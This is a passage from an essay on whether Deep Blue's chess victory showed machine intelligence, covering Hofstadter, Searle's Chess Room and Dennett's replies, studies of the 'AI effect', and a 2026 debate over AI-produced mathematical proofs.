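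The newer language models have shaken Hofstadter far more. In his Economist essay on neural networks, he reported asking GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes, and he concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. By June 2023 his view had changed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes an interview in which he said that systems like GPT-4 feel as if something in them merits the word "I". He now counted Kasparov's defeat among the events that had overturned his belief that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He was also surprised that "deep thinking" could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction.

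The interview also in effect answers Dennett's question about "brainchildren". Hofstadter thought machines of that kind would soon eclipse humanity. He said he hated the thought and that it was on his mind every day. Dennett blamed fear for denials that machines can think, but Hofstadter was most afraid after he had stopped denying it.

### Searle's Chess Room

Searle, who taught at Berkeley, had no interest in how well Deep Blue played. In 1996 he compared it to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. "Does the computer worry about its next move?" he asked. He gave the full argument in a review of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999.

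Searle imagines a man who doesn't know how to play chess, locked in a room. People outside pass in symbols that mean nothing to him but represent positions on a chessboard. He looks them up in a rule book, which tells him what symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he will win games, and the people outside will say that he understands chess. They will be wrong, because he doesn't even know that chess is involved. But he has done everything a computer does when it runs a chess program. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't give the man an understanding of chess, it doesn't give a computer one either.

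Searle's Chess Room Argument adapts his Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man answers questions in Chinese without knowing a word of the language. Both arguments rest on a distinction between simulating a process and duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, and Searle thinks a simulation of a brain would not be conscious either. He allows that people may call Deep Blue intelligent in an "observer-relative" sense, meaning that it gives us useful results. But he thinks it has no intelligence in the sense that applies to a person or a dog, because it has no mental life.

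Searle also made a version of the complaint that machines don't really play chess. He wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally" playing chess and that nothing remotely like that went on inside Deep Blue. Dennett's reply that computer chess is so similar to human chess can't persuade Searle, because his argument already grants that the man in the room wins.

Kurzweil replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed on 20 May. He argued that the man is only a small part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle answered that the man doesn't understand because he has only the symbols and the rules for handling them (syntax) and no way to get from these to what the symbols mean (semantics),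 and that the whole computer has no way either.

Searle's argument is weaker for chess than for Chinese. A Chinese word refers to something outside the language, such as a horse or a river, but a bishop in chess is little more than a piece that moves in a certain way. Searle says that, for the computer, its symbols could equally represent baseball plays or dance steps. But the program's rules for these symbols match the rules of chess and not those of baseball, so the symbols are not as empty of meaning as he suggests. The distinction between simulating and duplicating also matters less in chess, because a simulated chess move is still a chess move, whereas simulated digestion doesn't digest anything. Deep Blue therefore really did win the match, although Searle can still say that nobody inside the machine knew about it.

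### Dennett's earlier answer to Searle

Dennett and Hofstadter had reprinted and attacked the Chinese Room in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). When Searle reviewed the book harshly, Dennett wrote to The New York Review of Books, which printed the exchange on 24 June 1982. His letter defends the systems reply, the answer Kurzweil later gave. Searle had mocked the idea that a man might not understand Chinese while the man together with some "bits of paper" did. Dennett thought the phrase misleading, because a program that could hold a conversation in Chinese would be enormous. It sounds much more plausible that a man together with the Library of Congress and its staff could have abilities the man lacks.

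Dennett also argued that it matters which level of a system we are describing. Searle had said that insisting "I" understand English but my brain doesn't is as silly as insisting "I" digest pizza but my stomach doesn't. Dennett changed "digest" to "enjoy", since a person enjoys a pizza but no part of the person does.

Dennett's main argument concerned what he called control powers. A program that runs an oil refinery really controls it, rather than simulating control. Dennett said Searle had admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all of the brain's control over the body, including everything the person says about their own feelings. He asked what other power the brain could have, and where its effects would show up if not in behavior. He didn't believe in any such power. Searle replied that two systems can do the same thing in different ways, as a steam locomotive and an electric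 one can pull the same train at the same speed. He added that the man in the Chinese room could memorize the whole rule book and work outdoors, so that he was the entire system, and still not understand Chinese.

Behind Dennett's disbelief is his theory of the intentional stance, which he introduced in "Intentional Systems" (1971) with a chess computer as his example. He distinguishes three ways of predicting its next move:

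- From the physical stance, one works out what the electrical state of the machine will cause, which is hopeless in practice.
- From the design stance, one relies on knowing how the program works.
- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the machine knows the rules and wants to win, and asks what the best move would be.

Against a good program, a human opponent usually has to take the intentional stance. Kasparov did something similar in 1996 when he worked out the machine's "priorities" and played against them. In Dennett's view, anything whose behavior we can reliably predict from this stance has beliefs and desires in the same sense that people do. Searle objected in 1982 that this view turns mental states into a "stance" that observers adopt, so nothing literally has them. Dennett later answered that the patterns we pick out from this stance are real, whether or not anyone notices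 them.

If the theory is right, Deep Blue could have beliefs about a position however it found its moves, so Dennett didn't need to show that it and Kasparov search alike. For the same reason, the theory can't support his claim about search. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007), a blog post from the week after the essay, objected that we can usefully describe a system's behavior without necessarily learning how the system produces it. One reader commented that Searle's Chinese Room was a good response to Dennett's reasoning.

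Even by Dennett's standard, Deep Blue had only a thin understanding of chess. An observer could predict its moves well by assuming that it wanted to checkmate Kasparov, but it could not explain what checkmate is. The systems reply is most plausible for a program that can discuss anything, which is the kind Dennett had in mind in 1982.

### Where the three disagree

Hofstadter and Searle both refused to call Deep Blue a thinker, though they had disagreed in 1982 about whether a computer could have a mind. Hofstadter thought one could in principle, but that Deep Blue was much too simple. Searle thought no computer could have a mind merely by running a program, however complex. He accepted that the brain is a biological machine, and that people might one day build a conscious machine out of other materials if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

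Hofstadter and Searle also disagreed about whether the match diminished chess. Kurzweil had predicted that once a machine won, people would decide that chess wasn't important. Hofstadter did lower his opinion of the game, but Searle saw no reason to. He wrote that people built chess around human abilities and limits, so Deep Blue matters no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football.

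In 1996, Kasparov was closer to Dennett's view than Hofstadter or Searle was, since he was willing to see some intelligence in the machine's play. Searle scoffed when Friedel, Kasparov's adviser, said he could feel it too.

If researchers proved that Kasparov's brain had been running a search much like Deep Blue's, Kasparov would have to give up his idea that he and Deep Blue had completely different reasons for the same move. Hofstadter would have to admit that we can learn something from Deep Blue about how people play, and to say either that Kasparov had also been bypassing deep thought or that Deep Blue had been thinking. Searle wouldn't have to change his view. He would say that Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, while Kasparov was conscious of a chessboard as his brain did the searching.

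## Whether critics redefined intelligence after the win

Long before Deep Blue, people complained that critics kept changing what counts as intelligence. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Its best-known statement comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, around 1970. Writers usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but on the *CV* page of his website, Tesler gives his words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is a joke about a research field that gets no credit for finished work, while Tesler was talking about people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that whenever somebody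 got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

Dennett doesn't explicitly accuse critics of redefining intelligence, but his charge of "caviling" and his suspicion of wishful thinking or fear come close. Mind Hacks made the accusation outright in its post on his essay, saying that people used to regard playing chess as genuine artificial intelligence, then dismissed it once computers became good at it. The post doesn't name anyone who did both, so it's hard to tell whether anybody changed their mind or different people held the two views.

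Critics can also have a legitimate reason to drop a test. Dennett touches on it at the start of his MIT Technology Review essay when he asks whether the match had exposed chess as "not such a deep game after all", but he doesn't pursue the question. Suppose people use chess as a test because they think only a generally intelligent player could win. If a machine that plainly lacks general intelligence wins, they were wrong about the test and should give it up, as a doctor would give up a blood test that kept coming back positive for healthy patients. The AI effect is different because the only objection to the test is that a machine passed it.

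We should check whether a critic said before the win that success at chess would be enough to show intelligence. If the critic later retracted that claim, we can ask whether they had any reason besides the machine's success.

### Who had said that chess would be enough

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence. He had good reason to take this back, since Deep Blue had none of the other abilities he expected to come with winning. He also changed his mind before Kasparov lost, saying in a February 1996 report in The Spokesman-Review that a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him. He then made music and literature the test instead, which looks suspicious because computers had not mastered them. But when language models impressed him in 2023, he admitted it, whereas the AI effect would lead us to expect him to change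 the test again.

Searle never accepted performance as a test, and his Chinese Room argument is 17 years older than the match. In 1996 he called chess "a trivial game" from a mathematical point of view, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. That was just as true before computers existed, and Kasparov had just won when Searle said it, so he was not making excuses for a human loss. His position is consistent, but its weakness is that no chess result could ever have counted against it.

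Herbert Simon came closest to naming chess as a test of machine intelligence in advance and accepting the result. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, and he helped design a program that tried to imitate a grandmaster's thinking. The next year, in a paper with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. His prediction was about thirty years too early. In 1996 he said he hadn't understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. That gave him an excuse to stop treating chess as the test, but he still called what Deep Blue does thinking.

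However, a win can't have been Simon's reason for saying that Deep Blue thinks, because it had just lost the match. He held that any computer that searches selectively for an answer thinks to some degree. This standard is easy to meet, and a critic could say that Simon had relaxed his standard to include Deep Blue.

None of the three is a good example of the AI effect. The effect may fit popular opinion better, since Dennett says that people thought chess was the one feat that would always be beyond computers. But he gives no evidence that these same people later belittled Deep Blue.

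### Objections that have nothing to do with human uniqueness

McDermott rejected the complaint about "blind" search but still thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but couldn't recognize a chess piece, much less pick one up. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, the ability to react creatively to many kinds of situations. A machine could in principle pass this test, though a person who could do nothing except play chess would fail it. McDermott also admitted that he had been wrong to tell his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

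The demand for breadth predates Kasparov's defeat, so it wasn't invented to explain the defeat away. Dennis DeCoste, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* before the 1997 match. He said the success of brute force cast doubt on whether chess was complex enough to require more general methods, and noted that many of his colleagues had already moved on to Go, which seemed safe from brute force. He had "considerable doubts" that Deep Blue's approach would beat Kasparov, so he wasn't preparing an excuse. Still, his doubts about chess were a response to how well machines were playing it, so his paper doesn't rule out an AI effect that began before the match.

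John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, objected to the research more than to the machine. The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to work with. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes McCarthy's reply that competition and commerce had come before science, as if geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and concentrated on breeding winners. This criticism could be correct however intelligent Deep Blue was.

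DeCoste was keener on competitions, because they showed the weaknesses of both people and machines. But competition can also discourage scientists from sharing their work. He too complained that Deep Blue's builders had released few games and few details of their techniques, apparently in part to keep an edge over Kasparov.

### Evidence that people feel threatened

Dennett offers no evidence that fear lay behind the objections, but psychologists have since looked for such a motive. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began their work at Stanford after noticing how defensive people sounded about AlphaGo, a program that was beating the world's best Go players. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor or feeling love. The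 200 people they surveyed rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly more on the shared ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. In a later experiment, telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce this effect. Another examined whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Santoro and Monin count four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, all from before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

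Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI effect", but it differs somewhat from what Tesler described. They expected participants to downgrade logic and language as well, and participants didn't. Someone who decides that chess never required thought is downgrading an ability that machines share, and the experiments found no such downgrading. The result fits the Times editorial better, since the editorial listed qualities that might still set people apart. Participants also rated what is essential to being human, not whether a machine is intelligent.

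A newer study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find downgrading. Across three experiments with 920 people, participants rated agency, roughly the capacity to think and act for oneself, as less essential to humanity when robots seemed to have more of it. A sense that robots threatened human distinctiveness accounted for the change. The study differed from Santoro and Monin's experiments in testing a single trait and varying how much of it robots seemed to have, which may explain the different result.

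Research on art comes closer to Dennett's complaint, because the work stays the same and only the label changes. In four experiments with 1,708 people, reported in *Defending humankind*, participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans are creative. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* found a similar bias in a representative sample of 709 Americans, who judged a painting labeled as AI-made to be less creative, worth less money, and quicker to make. Some of this may be reasonable, since people also learn from the label how the painting was made, and they may think creativity depends on that.

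*AI-induced dehumanization* found that people came to see human employees as less human when machines showed social and emotional abilities, so machines don't always make people defend human uniqueness.

Even if fear drove the critics of 1997, they could still be right. A passenger who is terrified of flying may be right that the wing is cracked, and we would find out by inspecting the wing. Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word for something, and then they matter on both sides. IBM had computers to sell, and Simon had spent decades working on programs meant to think.

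Dennett's diagnosis also depends on his claim that the critics had no evidence. A critic who relied on the studies of chess players had good grounds for their view, so it needs no psychological explanation.

### The argument over mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians probably have more reason to feel threatened by AI than chess players did. djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the programs get, but a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude models.

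Critics of AI in mathematics have made nearly the same charge of brute force. *AI大战数学家，谁是赢家？* (2026), an article in China's Economic Daily (经济日报), called the method computation without understanding and referred to theorems obtained by exhaustive search. Stewartson wrote in *Mathocalypse* (2026) that chatbots can try "infinite combinations" of existing mathematics until something works.

The figures for OpenAI's release don't support this. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report an average of about three hours of computing per result, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A proof with only 20 steps and ten options at each step would have 10²⁰ possible routes, or five trillion for every token at the top of that range, so the model must have been extremely selective. Some results took more computing,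 but no amount of computing would make an exhaustive search through long proofs feasible.

A better skeptical argument appeared in August in Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which said that AI's results were generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. For example, AI had used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. An expert in algebraic number theory could probably have done the same, but had no particular reason to try.

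The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed that month that almost all of the most famous AI results were counterexamples. But he added, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), that AI could also prove difficult theorems, and that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are exceptions, but nobody would call it a counterexample.

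Leech and colleagues found that most of the 372 results in the October release were general proofs, and only 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. The August description of AI as mainly finding counterexamples was fair for the famous cases, but not as a general account of what AI can do.

The August article also said that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and offered the guess that it would do so "sooner rather than later". Critics of Deep Blue rarely named something AI had not done and also expected AI to do it. If AI now develops such a framework, anyone who asks for something else will be changing the standard after AI has met it.

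Some of the October results come close to that standard. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Inventing a code is more than recombining old ideas, though it is one new construction and not a whole theory.

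Recombination can be impressive too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. He called both solutions "deeply creative".

Another objection is that a proof nobody understands isn't worth much. Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This objection predates the release. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), published in April, opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves.

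But mathematicians hadn't always rewarded one another by that standard. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, admits that her profession made heroes of people for technical skill and number of publications, and often gave prizes more for productivity and reputation than for substance. She says these flaws appeared slowly, before AI became a major issue, but she published her criticism a month after OpenAI's release. Her criticism probably reflects both an old worry about using the wrong measure and a new reason to voice it.
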